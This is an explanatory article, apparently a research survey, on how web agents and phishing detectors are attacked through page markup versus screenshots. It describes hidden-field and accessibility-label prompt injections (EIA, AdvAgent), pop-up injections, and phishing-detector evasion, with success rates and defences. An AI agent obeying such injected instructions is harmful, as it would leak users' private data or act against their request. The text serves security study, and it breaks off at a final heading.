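# Attacks on Web Interfaces: What Can Be Changed in a Page's Markup and What in Its Screenshot

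## How does a web page's markup differ from its screenshot?

A web page is a set of text files and images that a browser turns into a picture. Most of the text is HTML, a language of nested tags that mark out headings, links and buttons. Style rules written in CSS set the colours, sizes and positions. The HTML and CSS together make up the page's markup. Visitors look at the picture and rarely at the markup. Software long examined the markup instead, because programs could search text easily but could barely search pictures. Models that take images as input now let software judge a page by its appearance, so an attacker who wants to fool the software can tamper with either the markup or the picture. A change to the markup may or may not alter the picture, and some changes to the picture don't appear in the markup.

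A conventional ad blocker compares the addresses and elements in a page with lists of known advertising. A visual ad blocker runs an image classifier over the pictures in a page, or over the rendered page, and hides whatever the classifier labels as an ad. Phishing detectors look for pages that imitate a bank or an email provider to collect passwords. Visual phishing detectors compare a page's logo or general appearance with those of well-known brands, and raise an alarm when the appearance matches a brand but the web address does not.

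Web agents go further than classifying. They are AI systems that carry out a user's task on websites by clicking, typing and buying. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a loop in which an application runs the model's actions, captures the updated screen and sends the picture back. Google's *Computer use* tool for its Gemini models works similarly, taking a prompt and a screenshot and returning an action such as a click. Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, can instead give an agent a text listing of the page's elements, each with a reference that the agent names to click it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the company's Claude models both methods. An agent that works from the picture has to turn "the Submit button" into a point on the screen. This task is called GUI grounding, and some models do only this.

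### From HTML to the image a model receives

Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* describes how Chrome processes a page. The browser first parses the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of page elements that it holds in memory. The DOM can differ from the HTML file because the parser silently repairs faulty tags and because scripts can add, remove or rewrite elements afterwards. A program that reads the file may therefore find different content from one that reads the DOM, even before the browser has drawn anything.

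The browser then works out a style for each element from the page's CSS and its own defaults, and computes a layout, which gives the size and position of everything it will draw. The layout omits some elements that are in the DOM, such as those styled "display: none", and includes some content that isn't, such as text that a style rule inserts before a paragraph. In the paint step, the browser decides the order of drawing, which determines which of two overlapping elements appears on top. Rasterisation then turns the drawing instructions into pixels, and compositing combines separately drawn layers into one frame. *RenderingNG architecture* divides the same process into twelve stages, several of which exist to keep scrolling and animation fast.

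Each rendering stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so an attacker who changes the markup can also change the screenshot, but editing the screenshot has no effect on the markup.

Software then has to capture the frame. According to MDN's *browsingContext.captureScreenshot command* page, the standard command captures only the visible part of the page unless the caller asks for the whole document. It saves a PNG by default, which keeps every pixel exactly, but the caller can choose JPEG, which discards fine detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that the operating system draws some dropdown menus outside the captured area, so they appear on the screen but not in the screenshot, and a model can seem to fail a task when it just cannot see the menu.

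The model may not receive that file at its original size either. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide explains that Claude's system counts an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and that the standard tier allows at most 1,568 patches and 1,568 pixels on the longest side. A 1920×1080 screenshot would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches, so the system shrinks it to 1456×819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560. Blank padding then fills out the last row of patches. Models on the high-resolution tier accept up to 4,784 patches and take the same screenshot at full size. The interface rejects oversized screenshots from the computer and browser toolsets, so the developer's application has to shrink them first.

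Shrinking a screenshot removes detail. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display is about 5 pixels wide at 1280×720. Shrinking can also reveal hidden text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack whose instructions become visible only after software downscales the image. Someone who inspects the full-size screenshot would not see the instructions that the model receives.

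### What each form leaves out

A screenshot doesn't show where links lead, which is the largest loss of information from the markup. It shows a button's text but not the address the button opens. It also omits hidden elements and the labels that developers write for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users.

Those labels feed the accessibility tree, which many web agents read. According to *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, the browser derives this tree from the DOM. It drops what matters only for visual presentation and keeps each element's role (link, checkbox), name, state and value. A name can come from a visible label or from a text alternative, such as an image description, that sighted visitors never see.

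A page's accessibility tree can include elements that are missing from the screenshot and omit elements that appear in it. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from the web standards body W3C, includes a heading that is invisible because it sits thousands of pixels off screen, but is still in the tree. Another heading has an attribute that removes it from the tree without changing its appearance. In a third example, a hidden heading supplies the name of a visible one, so a sighted visitor reads "Accessibility Conformance Testing rules" where the tree has "ACT rules".

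The tree leaves out some of the markup. In Anthropic's sample output, a link appears with its role, name and reference number, but not its address. An agent reading this listing therefore knows no more about where the link leads than one reading the screenshot. The agent could find out by running a script on the page, but Anthropic leaves that function off by default.

Other content exists only in the pixels. When a photo or banner contains words, the markup holds the image's address and perhaps a text alternative, but the words themselves are not in the page's text. Interfaces that a script draws directly onto a canvas, and embedded video, often have no useful entry in the accessibility tree. Overlap and final colours follow from the markup in principle, but a program that reads only HTML would have to redo the browser's layout and paint to learn that a banner covers a warning or that grey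 text sits on a grey photo. W3C defines content as "visible" if making it fully transparent would change the rendered pixels somewhere a visitor can see or scroll to, so checking visibility also requires rendering the page.

When someone clicks on a page, the browser finds the DOM element at that position and, unless a script intervenes, opens the element's link, as Harrelson describes. An agent that sees only screenshots therefore uses the picture to choose where to click, but the markup it cannot see determines what the click does. Zhang and colleagues built their test pages around this gap. Their pop-ups show ordinary wording such as "Your session has expired" above a button whose destination appears only in the HTML. The same wording could lead to a file download, a false sign-in page or a request for permissions. Some agents in their study received a list of page elements, but the list,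 as described, gave only an index, a role and a label for each element, and so still omitted the address.

### Three meanings of "access"

In papers on these attacks, "access" to a page's structure or image can mean access by the model, the attacker or the tester.

Developers decide what a model reads, and a defence can read different inputs from the agent it protects. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in content that a model reads. The detector receives only the raw screenshot, without the page's HTML or the user's request.

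What an attacker can edit depends on the attacker's position. Du and colleagues consider two attackers against the same screenshot-only agents: a seller who uploads doctored product images to a shopping site, and the site's owner, who controls the whole page. The agent's input is a picture in both cases, but the owner can change that picture by rewriting the HTML. An agent that sees only images can therefore face an attacker who edits more than images. Testers can easily overlook this and study pixel noise when the likelier attacker would just add a pop-up.

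Testers often have powers that neither the model nor the attacker has. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, studied agents that read a screenshot together with an accessibility tree. The browser makes both from one DOM, so the HTML that their attacker injects changes both at once. To find out which channel did the damage, they also ran trials that paired an altered screenshot with a clean tree, and an altered tree with a clean screenshot. That is good experimental practice. But the attacker in their threat model could not have produced either mismatch with the same injection, so those trials measure the model's sensitivity to each channel and say little about the risk from that attacker. (Other edits do split the channels, as W3C's off-screen heading does.)

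### Threat models and success rates

Zhang and colleagues give an unusually explicit threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker wants the agent to sign in, grant a permission or download a file on the attacker's page. The stronger of their two attackers knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to the model's weights, the internal parameters set during training. This attacker can show a pop-up through an advertisement slot or an injected overlay, control the page behind the pop-up's button, and try the attack on the defended agent for up to ten rounds. The threat model rules out changing the user's task or altering individual pixels.

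An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights and black-box otherwise. The distinction matters most for pixel perturbations, which attackers often compute from the model's own gradients. For other attacks it is rather coarse, because two black-box attackers can know very different amounts. Liu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who cannot see the agent's prompt, whereas the attacker just described, also black-box, has read the defence's instructions.

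Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, varies just as much with its definition. Zhang and colleagues record three levels: diversion, when the agent lands on the attacker's page; engagement, when it interacts with that page; and compromise, when it completes the harmful action. An earlier pop-up test that they use for comparison counted a click on the pop-up as success. For a download, one click counts as compromise, while on a fake sign-in page any typed text does, even if it isn't a password. Liu and colleagues instead check whether what the agent gives away contains the user's synthetic private data. Typing nonsense into a fake sign-in form would therefore count as a successful attack under Zhang and colleagues' definition but not under Liu and colleagues'.

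### A shop page with a "Pay" button

A hypothetical shop page has a product photo, a price and a link styled as a button that reads "Pay". Someone makes one of three edits to it.

A change to a web page can affect its markup, its screenshot, or both. If someone changes the address in the "Pay" button's link tag, the click leads somewhere else, but the browser ordinarily draws the button exactly as before, and a GUI grounding model asked to find it returns the same point on the screen. If someone puts a different photo on the server under the old file name, the picture changes while the HTML, including the photo's text alternative, stays identical. If the new photo has "Sold out" written across it, those words appear in the screenshot but not in the page's text. If someone renames the button "Continue", the text in the DOM changes, and the new word appears in both the accessibility tree and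 the screenshot.

The table gives the effect on each kind of model. "Differs" means that the model's input is different from what it would have been on the untouched page.

| Edit | Reads screenshot | Reads accessibility tree | Reads full HTML | Reads screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New destination | Same | Same, if the tree lists only roles and names | Differs | Same, on the same condition |
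| New pixels in the photo | Differs | Same | Same | Differs in the screenshot only |
| Button renamed | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs in both |

A change in the input does not necessarily alert the model, because it sees the page only once, with no clean copy for comparison, and "Continue" is an ordinary label for a shop's button. The last row also depends on the shop's markup. If a developer gave the button a separate name for screen readers, changing the visible word leaves the name in the accessibility tree as "Pay".

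The seller who supplies the photo can make only the photo edit, while the shop's owner can make all three, and the difficulty of getting into either position varies a good deal. A tester with a saved screenshot can swap the photo and paint "Continue" over "Pay" convincingly enough to simulate a real renaming, but can't change the destination because an image file doesn't store one.

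## At which points can an attacker make changes, and what does each cost?

The shop-page edits all changed the page itself. An attacker could instead tamper with the software that examines the page. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) sorts attacks on phishing detectors by where the attacker makes the change.

The detectors they study don't look at pictures. A program first turns a website into a list of numbers called features, such as the length of its address or the proportion of its links that lead to other sites. A trained model then labels the list as phishing or harmless. In a simplified version of the authors' notation:

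x → F(x) → M(F(x)) = y

Here x is the website, F(x) its features, M the model and y the verdict. An evasion attack adds a change, ε, somewhere along this line so that a phishing site gets the verdict "harmless". Take a site whose address is 40 characters long, when the attacker would like the model to receive a smaller number:

- **Website change.** The attacker really does move the site to a 20-character address, so x becomes x + ε and everything after it follows.
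- **Preprocessing change.** The address stays as it is, but the attacker has tampered with the program that extracts the features, and it records a length of 20. The detector then checks that the features are consistent with one another.
- **Model-input change.** The attacker overwrites the features after those checks, and can enter a length of 0, which no address has.

Apruzzese and colleagues judge that changing the website costs an attacker far less than changing the detector's preprocessing, which in turn costs less than changing the model's input. Phishers can freely edit their pages because they own them. The easiest attacks in the study took about a dozen lines of code and a rough idea, available from published papers, of what detectors measure. A preprocessing change requires write access to the detector, for example to plant a rule that reports one particular address as short. A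 model-input change requires deeper access, past the consistency checks, to a part that the detector's operator has probably tailored to its own setting. The researchers based this ranking on their own judgement. They didn't measure working hours, and they invite others to find a way to do so.

Even an attacker who only edits the website may need information about the detector that is hard to get. For example, finding the exact address length at which a detector starts to flag a site as suspicious takes an insider or a lot of probing. The paper cites an earlier attack on Google's phishing filter that needed more than 24 hours of constant queries.

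### Features that no page could have

Computing a page's features is easy, but building a page from a list of features may be impossible, which researchers call the inverse mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker may compute a change to the features that fools the model, then find that no real object has those features. Its main example is Android malware, but the same reasoning applies to web pages.

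Even when a suitable page exists, an edit that moves one feature tends to move others. If T is the edit, then

F(T(x)) = F(x) + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is whatever came along with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features, and they can push the verdict either way.

*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), an extended version of the earlier study, works out how hiding a long address behind a link-shortening service would change a detector's 57 features. It sets 20 features to the harmless end of the scale and 11 to the phishing end. Shortening can count against the phisher because using a shortener is itself suspicious, and because images and scripts stored on the phisher's own site would start to count as external, since the site's address now appears to belong to the shortening service.

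Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a workable attack. An edit available to the attacker must produce the change. The edited object must still do its job, which for a phishing page means collecting passwords. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and it must survive automatic processing such as image compression. A change to a model's input is realisable if the assumed attacker could produce it by editing what they control, so the same change can be realisable for one attacker and not for another.

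They also prove that an attack from outside can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model. Proving the converse requires the extra assumption that the attacker knows edits that can set every feature to any permitted value. So a test showing that no permitted feature change fools the detector would also show that no page edit can, but a successful attack on the features doesn't establish that any page could produce them.

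Outside attacks are still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and evaded the malware classifier DREBIN and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app. But the obstacle also exists in other fields. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes it as a significant barrier for attackers who must alter actual network traffic, and criticizes existing work on such attacks for not testing whether the altered traffic still does harm.

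Apruzzese and colleagues reply that the inverse mapping problem is "irrelevant if the attacker has write access" to the detector. Someone who can change the feature values F(x) directly doesn't need a page that produces them. Their example is an attacker who has compromised a device running a phishing detector, particularly one whose code is public. On this view, earlier experiments that altered only features were valid.

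That is correct, but it justifies the experiments by assuming a different attacker, one who has already broken into the victim's device or a company's security system. The authors concede that this raises the cost, and they call such access "very unlikely in the context of phishing", where attacks are cheap and most attempts fail anyway. They also softened their description of the supposed weaknesses of past work, from "are not, in fact, weaknesses" in 2022 to "not necessarily weaknesses" in 2024.

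An attacker whose malware can rewrite a detector's features may have little reason to do so, because the same malware can probably rewrite the verdict as well, or just record the password as the victim types it. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude changes to the verdict from their scheme because these have nothing to do with the model. That is reasonable for a study of machine learning, but a real intruder would have no reason to avoid such changes. Fooling the model from inside makes most sense for someone who can reach only part of the detector.

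### Eighteen detectors and twelve attacks

To compare the three points of attack, Apruzzese and colleagues built 18 detectors from two published collections of pages (δPhish and Zenodo), three learning methods and three sets of features. The sets are 35 features of the address, 22 features of the HTML, and all 57 together. The researchers call the HTML features the page's "representation", but none of the features describes what the page looks like, and the researchers state that they didn't test detectors that analyse images.

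They repeated the procedure 50 times with fresh random samples, which gave 900 trained models. For each collection, they took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught and altered each in 12 ways. There are 12 attacks because each of four kinds of attacker targets the address, the HTML or both. Two of the attackers edit only the website, one with a rough idea of the features and the other with exact knowledge of some of the detector's thresholds. Of the other two, one makes preprocessing changes and the other makes model-input changes. None of them gets any feedback from the detector.

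The low-effort website attack replaces the page's address with one that looks like a shortened link. It also adds 50 invisible links to the δPhish pages, or rewrites the links on the Zenodo pages so that the detector's count should miss them. The table, with figures from Yuan and colleagues, shows the average share of phishing pages that detectors using all 57 features still caught when the attacker changed both the address and the HTML.

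| Collection and method | No attack | Cheap website edit | Informed website edit | Preprocessing change | Model-input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, logistic regression | 86% | 36% | 63% | 32% | 0% |
| δPhish, random forest | 95% | 77% | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| δPhish, neural network | 95% | 84% | 87% | 82% | 4% |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98% | 32% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97% | 94% | 94% | 21% | 3% |
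| Zenodo, neural network | 97% | 94% | 83% | 99% | 15% |

The 2022 abstract reports statistically significant damage of 3–10% from the realistic attacks and describes some detectors as "immune". That range fits some pairings of detector and attack, but others fall far outside it. Logistic regression, the simplest method, lost 50 percentage points on one collection and 66 on the other.

"Immune", the word used for the random forest on Zenodo, is too strong as well. The random forest and the neural network both fell from 97% to 94% on average on the same pages. The neural network counts as affected because its drop had a p-value of 0.002. The random forest's results varied far more from run to run, so its p-value was 0.22 and its drop could easily be chance. The detectors that used only the address are a clearer case of escaping harm. On δPhish, they caught the same share of pages after the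 HTML edits as before, because they never read the HTML.

Blind edits can also make phishing pages easier to detect. The random forest that used only addresses caught 56% of the δPhish pages before the attacker shortened the addresses and 84% afterwards.

Changing the model's input defeated all six detectors in the table. But the attacker who did this set 47 of the 57 features to their most harmless value, whether or not any website could have that combination, while the attacker who changed the website deliberately targeted only two. The comparison therefore shows how much freedom an attacker gains at the model's input, but it can't separate the effect of where the changes are made from the effect of changing so many features.

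The preprocessing results are more mixed, and they illustrate the inverse mapping problem. The researchers simulated these attacks by predicting how link shortening and HTML edits would alter the features, then writing in the predicted values. For the random forest on Zenodo, the predicted features cut detection to 21%, while informed edits to the actual pages left it at 94%. The error was in the opposite direction for the neural network, which detected 99% with the predicted features and 83% with the edited pages. The researchers stress the cases in which the two detection rates were close, but a tester who had only the feature-level figures couldn't have known which cases those were.

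An attack that is harder to carry out isn't always stronger. Yuan and colleagues later tried 24 more edits to the page's HTML. Adding a large amount of hidden content cut the combined random forest's detection on δPhish from 94.5% to 3.7% without changing the page's appearance. Deleting the page's forms during preprocessing, which would require a break-in, lowered detection by only 1 to 8 points for the δPhish detectors that read HTML. However, the hidden-content edit was the most effective of the invisible ones, and an attacker who gets no feedback wouldn't know to choose it.

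It might not have worked on other detectors either. Yuan and colleagues also tried their edits on eight HTML-only detectors from an industry competition. The most effective invisible edit lowered two detectors' confidence that the pages were phishing from about 0.9 to 0.02, but raised four others' confidence by 0.01. Developers still test HTML-based detectors against the 2022 attacks. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports a measurable but limited drop for its own system.

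### Editing a stored screenshot

The same scheme applies to visual models. The website x is still the page, but F now stands for rendering the page, capturing the frame and resizing it, and F(x) is the grid of pixels that the model receives. Someone who alters a saved screenshot is changing data inside the victim's pipeline, after the browser has rendered the page. That is a preprocessing change, or a model-input change if the edit comes after resizing. An outside attacker can get the same result only if some edit to the page would make the browser produce the altered screenshot.

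Images are the standard case in which the inverse mapping problem does not arise. Pierazzi and colleagues use them as an example of a field where the attacker can set every feature independently, because the features are pixels and the attacker supplies the image file. But on the web, the attacker usually supplies markup, or one image among many, and the browser makes the screenshot, so the attacker usually can't set every pixel independently.

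For a site's owner, the gap is often small because the owner can fill the window with a single image or have a script draw whatever they like. *PP3D* (2025), which presents a visual defence against manipulative pages, describes owners who already use both methods to hide wording from text-based detectors, or use a custom font that displays meaningless characters as "Download". Exact pixel values are harder to control because they also depend on the visitor's display. *WebInject* (2025) distinguishes the page's raw pixels from the screenshot's pixels and trains a neural network to approximate the conversion for each target monitor.

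Even a page's owner can't make some of the edits that a tester can make to a screenshot. If the screenshot includes the browser's address bar, a tester can paint "yourbank.com" into it, but a page can't draw there with ordinary markup. That edit would change the verdict of a phishing detector that compares a page's appearance with its address, but the test wouldn't show what a phisher could do.

A seller on someone else's site can change far less than the site's owner can. Suppose the seller's photo takes up 300 by 300 pixels of a 1456×819 screenshot, or about 7.5% of it. The seller then can't spread a faint perturbation over the whole screenshot, although the site's owner might come close. Any perturbation in the photo must also survive whatever resizing and compression the site applies to uploads.

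### Who can edit what on a live page

A site's owner controls everything the server sends. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of attacks on phishing detectors that use language models, lists this as HTML, CSS, JavaScript, external resources such as images, and web addresses. Research on web agents often assumes an attacker with this control. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) points out that WebInject needs control of the entire rendered page. The attack in that paper instead perturbs one piece of content that appears among others.

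*AdInject* (2025) assumes an attacker who reaches web agents only through ordinary ad delivery, and presents this as a stricter and more realistic threat model. How much an ad can change depends on how the site includes it. Browsers isolate an ad in a separate frame from the rest of the page, but if the site runs the ad network's script directly, that script can rewrite the whole DOM.

Browser extensions can change a page after it reaches the browser. According to Chrome's *Content scripts* documentation, an extension's scripts can read the pages a user visits and change them through the DOM. The extension's host permissions, described in Chrome's *Declare permissions* page, contain site patterns that limit where it can do this. The edits exist only in that user's browser, so an agent working there would receive them, but a detector that fetches its own copy of the page from a server would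 not.

Of the attackers in the table, only malware on the user's device can normally alter a screenshot after capture, and only if the capture happens on that device. It cannot reach an agent that runs in a remote browser.

| Attacker | Can edit | Normally cannot edit | Price of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | All markup, scripts, images and link destinations, and so almost any picture within the page area | The browser's address bar; a screenshot after capture | A domain and hosting, or a break-in at someone else's site |
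| Advertising network | Its own slot, including the ad's link; the whole page if the site runs the network's script directly | The rest of the page, if the ad sits in a separate frame | A contract with the site; for a single advertiser, the price of an ad and passing any review |
| Seller or user who uploads content | Their own photos and text, as the site stores and displays them | Layout, buttons and other people's content, unless the site fails to filter out code | An account |
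| Browser extension | The DOM of any page it has permission for, and so the resulting picture and link destinations | Sites outside its permissions; copies of the page loaded elsewhere | Persuading the user to install it and grant access |
| Malware on the user's device | The displayed page, screenshots captured there, and the features or verdict of a detector running there | Detectors and agents running on other machines | A break-in on each device |

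## What can be changed in the markup without changing the screenshot?

Anyone who controls a page's markup can edit it in many ways that leave the picture alone. If h is the page's HTML and I(h) is the screenshot a browser makes from it, an edit that turns h into h′ preserves the page's appearance when

I(h) = I(h′)

Changing the destination of the shop's "Pay" button left the screenshot unchanged. Researchers also call edits "invisible" when they change the screenshot slightly, and some of their results depend on that slight change.

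### Which readers each edit can affect

| Edit | Program that reads the HTML | Agent that reads the accessibility tree | Model that reads only the screenshot | Can it change what a click does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element with "display: none" | Affected | Normally not | Not affected | No |
| Transparent or off-screen element | Affected | Usually affected | Not affected, unless the element shifts the layout | Yes, if it lies over a button |
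| Label, text alternative or other attribute | Affected | Affected by names and labels, not by comments | Not affected | No |
| Link or form destination | Affected | Only if the tree lists addresses | Not affected | Yes |
| Reordered or redundant code | Affected | Depends on the edit | Not affected | Not normally |
| Change after the screenshot | Only if it reads the page again | Only if it reads the page again | Not until the next screenshot | Yes |

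An element with "display: none" takes up no space and normally drops out of the accessibility tree, while a transparent element still takes up space and stays in the tree. An attacker can also put an instruction in an existing element's label, without adding a new element. *Not an A11y* (2026) describes an Android app that shows harmless content on the screen and exposes a malicious instruction only through the accessibility tree. Redundant code can include extra hidden links, or decoy elements scattered among the letters of "Sponsored" so that a text search misses the word but visitors can still read it.

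Website owners already use most of these hiding places. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,400 instructions aimed at AI systems on public web pages and in server responses. About 70% were in places a browser never draws, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page. Among the instructions in ordinary page elements, the most common hiding methods were low contrast with the background (2,397 cases), another element on top (1,860) and a position outside the visible window (1,802), while only 20 used full transparency.

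Their definition of "non-visible" is broad, though, and includes any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum. People can often read text somewhat below that ratio, so some of these instructions could appear in a screenshot, and a visual model might read them.

### Phishing pages that look the same

The attackers who edited phishing pages in the *SpacePhish* experiments got no feedback from the detectors, so they couldn't know which edits helped. In *Raze to the Ground*, by Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), the attacker can submit a page to the detector, read its confidence that the page is phishing, and try again.

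Researchers worked out what each of the 22 HTML features in *SpacePhish* measures, then designed 14 edits to defeat those features without changing how the page looks or works. They added two more edits from the earlier study. Several edits exploit differences between the HTML file and the DOM. For example, a phishing form often sends passwords to another site, which is treated as a sign of phishing. One edit writes a harmless destination into the file and adds a script that restores the real one when the page loads. A program that reads only the file finds the harmless address, but the victim's browser uses the real one. Another feature checks for sections hidden with "display: none", so the attacker hides them with an attribute that the feature doesn't check.

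To find a good combination, the search tries 11 of the edits once each and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence. The other five edits add links, and the right number of links depends on the page, so the search tries all five in each of five rounds and keeps the best one from each round if it lowers the confidence further. The search takes at most 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries.

Montaruli and colleagues attacked six detectors: a convolutional neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression, each trained once on HTML features alone and once on both HTML and address features. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless pages, the detectors caught between 72% and 97% of 100 phishing pages from the δPhish collection. After about 30 queries, they caught none. With the simple edit from 2022, which adds 50 hidden links, the same detectors still caught between 33% and 96%.

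The result shows how much feedback helps an attacker, but the attack needs a detector that returns a numerical score, and the features of the detectors tested were mostly fixed patterns and ratios that anyone could look up. The researchers left commercial detectors to future work. None of the six detectors used the page's appearance, and a detector that compares screenshots with known brands would have received the same picture before and after the attack.

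### An invisible form field

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used invisible edits against web agents. In its Environmental Injection Attack, the attacker is either a malicious developer at a website or someone who has contaminated a code library that the site uses. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the agent to do. The goal is to steal either a single item of personal data, such as a name or an email address, or the user's whole request, which for a flight booking might include the dates, the cities and the email address.

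The target was SeeAct, a framework that chooses each action in two stages:

d = π₁(i, T, A)

a = π₂(i, h, d, T, A)

Here, i is the screenshot, h the HTML, T the user's task and A the list of earlier actions. In the first stage, π₁, the model receives the screenshot and writes a description, d, of the next step, including which element to use, what to do with it and what to type. In the second stage, π₂, the model also receives the HTML and turns d into an action, a, on a particular element.

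Suppose the user wants to buy a gift card for a friend. The attacker adds a second field for the recipient's name, sets its opacity to zero, and attaches an instruction that presents it as the correct place for the name. In the first stage, the agent receives an ordinary-looking screenshot and correctly decides to type the friend's name. In the second stage, it finds two suitable fields in the HTML and may choose the wrong one. One second after the typing stops, a script sends the name to the attacker and deletes the extra field so the agent can continue the purchase.

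Liao and colleagues tried three versions of the field. Two put it in a new form, with the instruction either in the form's text or in an accessibility label. The third copied the real field, including its style and naming, and put the instruction in a label on the copy. They placed each version at eight positions in the page and tested it on 177 action steps from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on saved copies of real websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the injected field and typed almost exactly the right value. The table gives the results at zero opacity, and its last three columns are averages over the eight positions.

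| Model running SeeAct | Steps done correctly without an attack | Highest attack success | New form, instruction in text | New form, instruction in label | Copied field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 70% | 45% | 44% | 38% |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 49% | 35% | 22% | 18% |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 16% | 11% | 6% | 5% |

A copied field fooled GPT-4V 70% of the time when it was just above the real one in the DOM tree, but only 4% of the time at the lowest position on the page. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly where on the page the agent will enter the data, but not what the data will be.

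Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but they tested only three models. An attack counts as successful only if the agent also types the right value, which more capable models are more likely to do. The smallest model completed only 10% of the steps on clean pages, so much of its apparent resistance is probably incompetence.

The attack wasn't always strictly invisible, either. A transparent field still takes up space, and the script that inserted the fields automatically sometimes left an odd gap in the page. The researchers showed five pages where the field fit almost seamlessly, but the success rates come from the automatic insertions. The gap contains no words, however, so the first stage couldn't have gotten the text to type from it.

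### Why the full request stayed safe at zero opacity

When Liao and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the user's whole request, the success rate was zero. They traced this to the first stage, which reads only the screenshot. The transparent instruction doesn't appear there, so the model still described the normal next step, such as typing the recipient's name. The second stage did read the instruction, but the description it had received already specified what to type. The instruction could therefore change where the model typed the name, but the model still typed only the name.

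Raising the opacity from 0 to 0.2 made the instruction faintly visible in the screenshot. The first stage could then read it, and GPT-4V leaked the full request in up to 16% of the steps. The two Llava models still never leaked it, probably because they were worse at reading faint text and following instructions. This version, called Relaxed-EIA, changes the page's appearance, and an attentive user could notice the change.

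The difference between 0% and 16% matters because agents make it newly possible to steal the full request, which the user gives to the agent and never types on the page. An attacker with this much control over a site has simpler ways to collect a name. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary malicious script can copy whatever anyone types into the real field. The invisible attack was good at stealing data such as names, but it failed to steal the full request.

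*MIRAGE* (2026), which presents a rival attack, is too sweeping when it calls the need to edit a site's HTML "largely impractical". Liao and colleagues cite the backdoor planted in XZ, a widely used software library, as evidence that contaminated libraries do occur. But the attacker still has to get into a site where the user's agent will enter private data.

The defences tested did little. VirusTotal, a service that scans for malware, flagged none of the altered pages, since the injected instructions were ordinary sentences. Warning the agent about injections in its system prompt left the success rates almost unchanged. A filter could remove every element with zero opacity, but many legitimate pages make elements transparent at first and then fade them in.

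### Instructions in labels

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also attacks SeeAct, but it puts its text only in attributes such as accessibility labels, which take up no space, so the screenshot stays the same. The attacker wants the agent to use the right field but enter the wrong value, for example to buy NVIDIA shares when the user asked for Microsoft.

AdvAgent trains a language model to write the injected text. GPT-4 first produces ten candidates for each training task, and the researchers try them all on the agent. They then train a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on the candidates that worked, and train it again to prefer those over the ones that failed. The second round of training raised the average success rate against GPT-4V from 69.5% to 97.5%. Small differences in wording often determined whether an attack worked, and in one case changing a single pronoun made a failed attack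 succeed.

The experiments used 440 tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, with 240 for training and 200 for testing. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on average against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hand-written injections from an earlier attack worked 45% of the time on GPT-4V, and injections that GPT-4 wrote without this training worked 64% of the time. Three standard defences, which warn the model or mark off the user's request more clearly, still left the success rate on Gemini at 88.8% to 89.8%.

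Those rates depend on access to the target agent. Text that worked on GPT-4V worked on Gemini only 18% of the time, so the attacker needs many trials on the target's own model. The text also has to go next to the element the agent is about to use. Moving it from just after that element to just before it cut success on GPT-4V to 71% on average, and to 26% in finance. The researchers scored single steps, so an agent might still have noticed the wrong company before completing the purchase.

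AdvAgent also complicates the explanation for EIA's failure. SeeAct's first stage reads only the screenshot here too, so it should have described typing "Microsoft". The agent typed something else, which suggests that a well-chosen label can make the second stage override the description. If so, a first stage that reads only pixels gives partial protection, and EIA with better wording might have leaked full requests at zero opacity.

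Both studies used models that OpenAI and Google have long since replaced. More recent tests found much lower rates, though with weaker attacks. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found on the web and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text with the tags stripped out, and in 1.1% when they received HTML. The researchers attribute the gap to the markup, which shows a model that an instruction is hidden, whereas plain text mixes the instruction in with everything else. Part of the gap arose because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. But leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so the researchers' explanation probably holds.

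*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 43 hidden attacks from the software-sharing site GitHub against five current models. Four models never obeyed, and the fifth, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, obeyed eight times. The results show that careless hidden instructions now mostly fail. But the test used coding agents, and the attackers wrote their text without the kind of feedback AdvAgent uses, so the results don't show how a current web agent would respond to text trained to fool it.

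### After the screenshot

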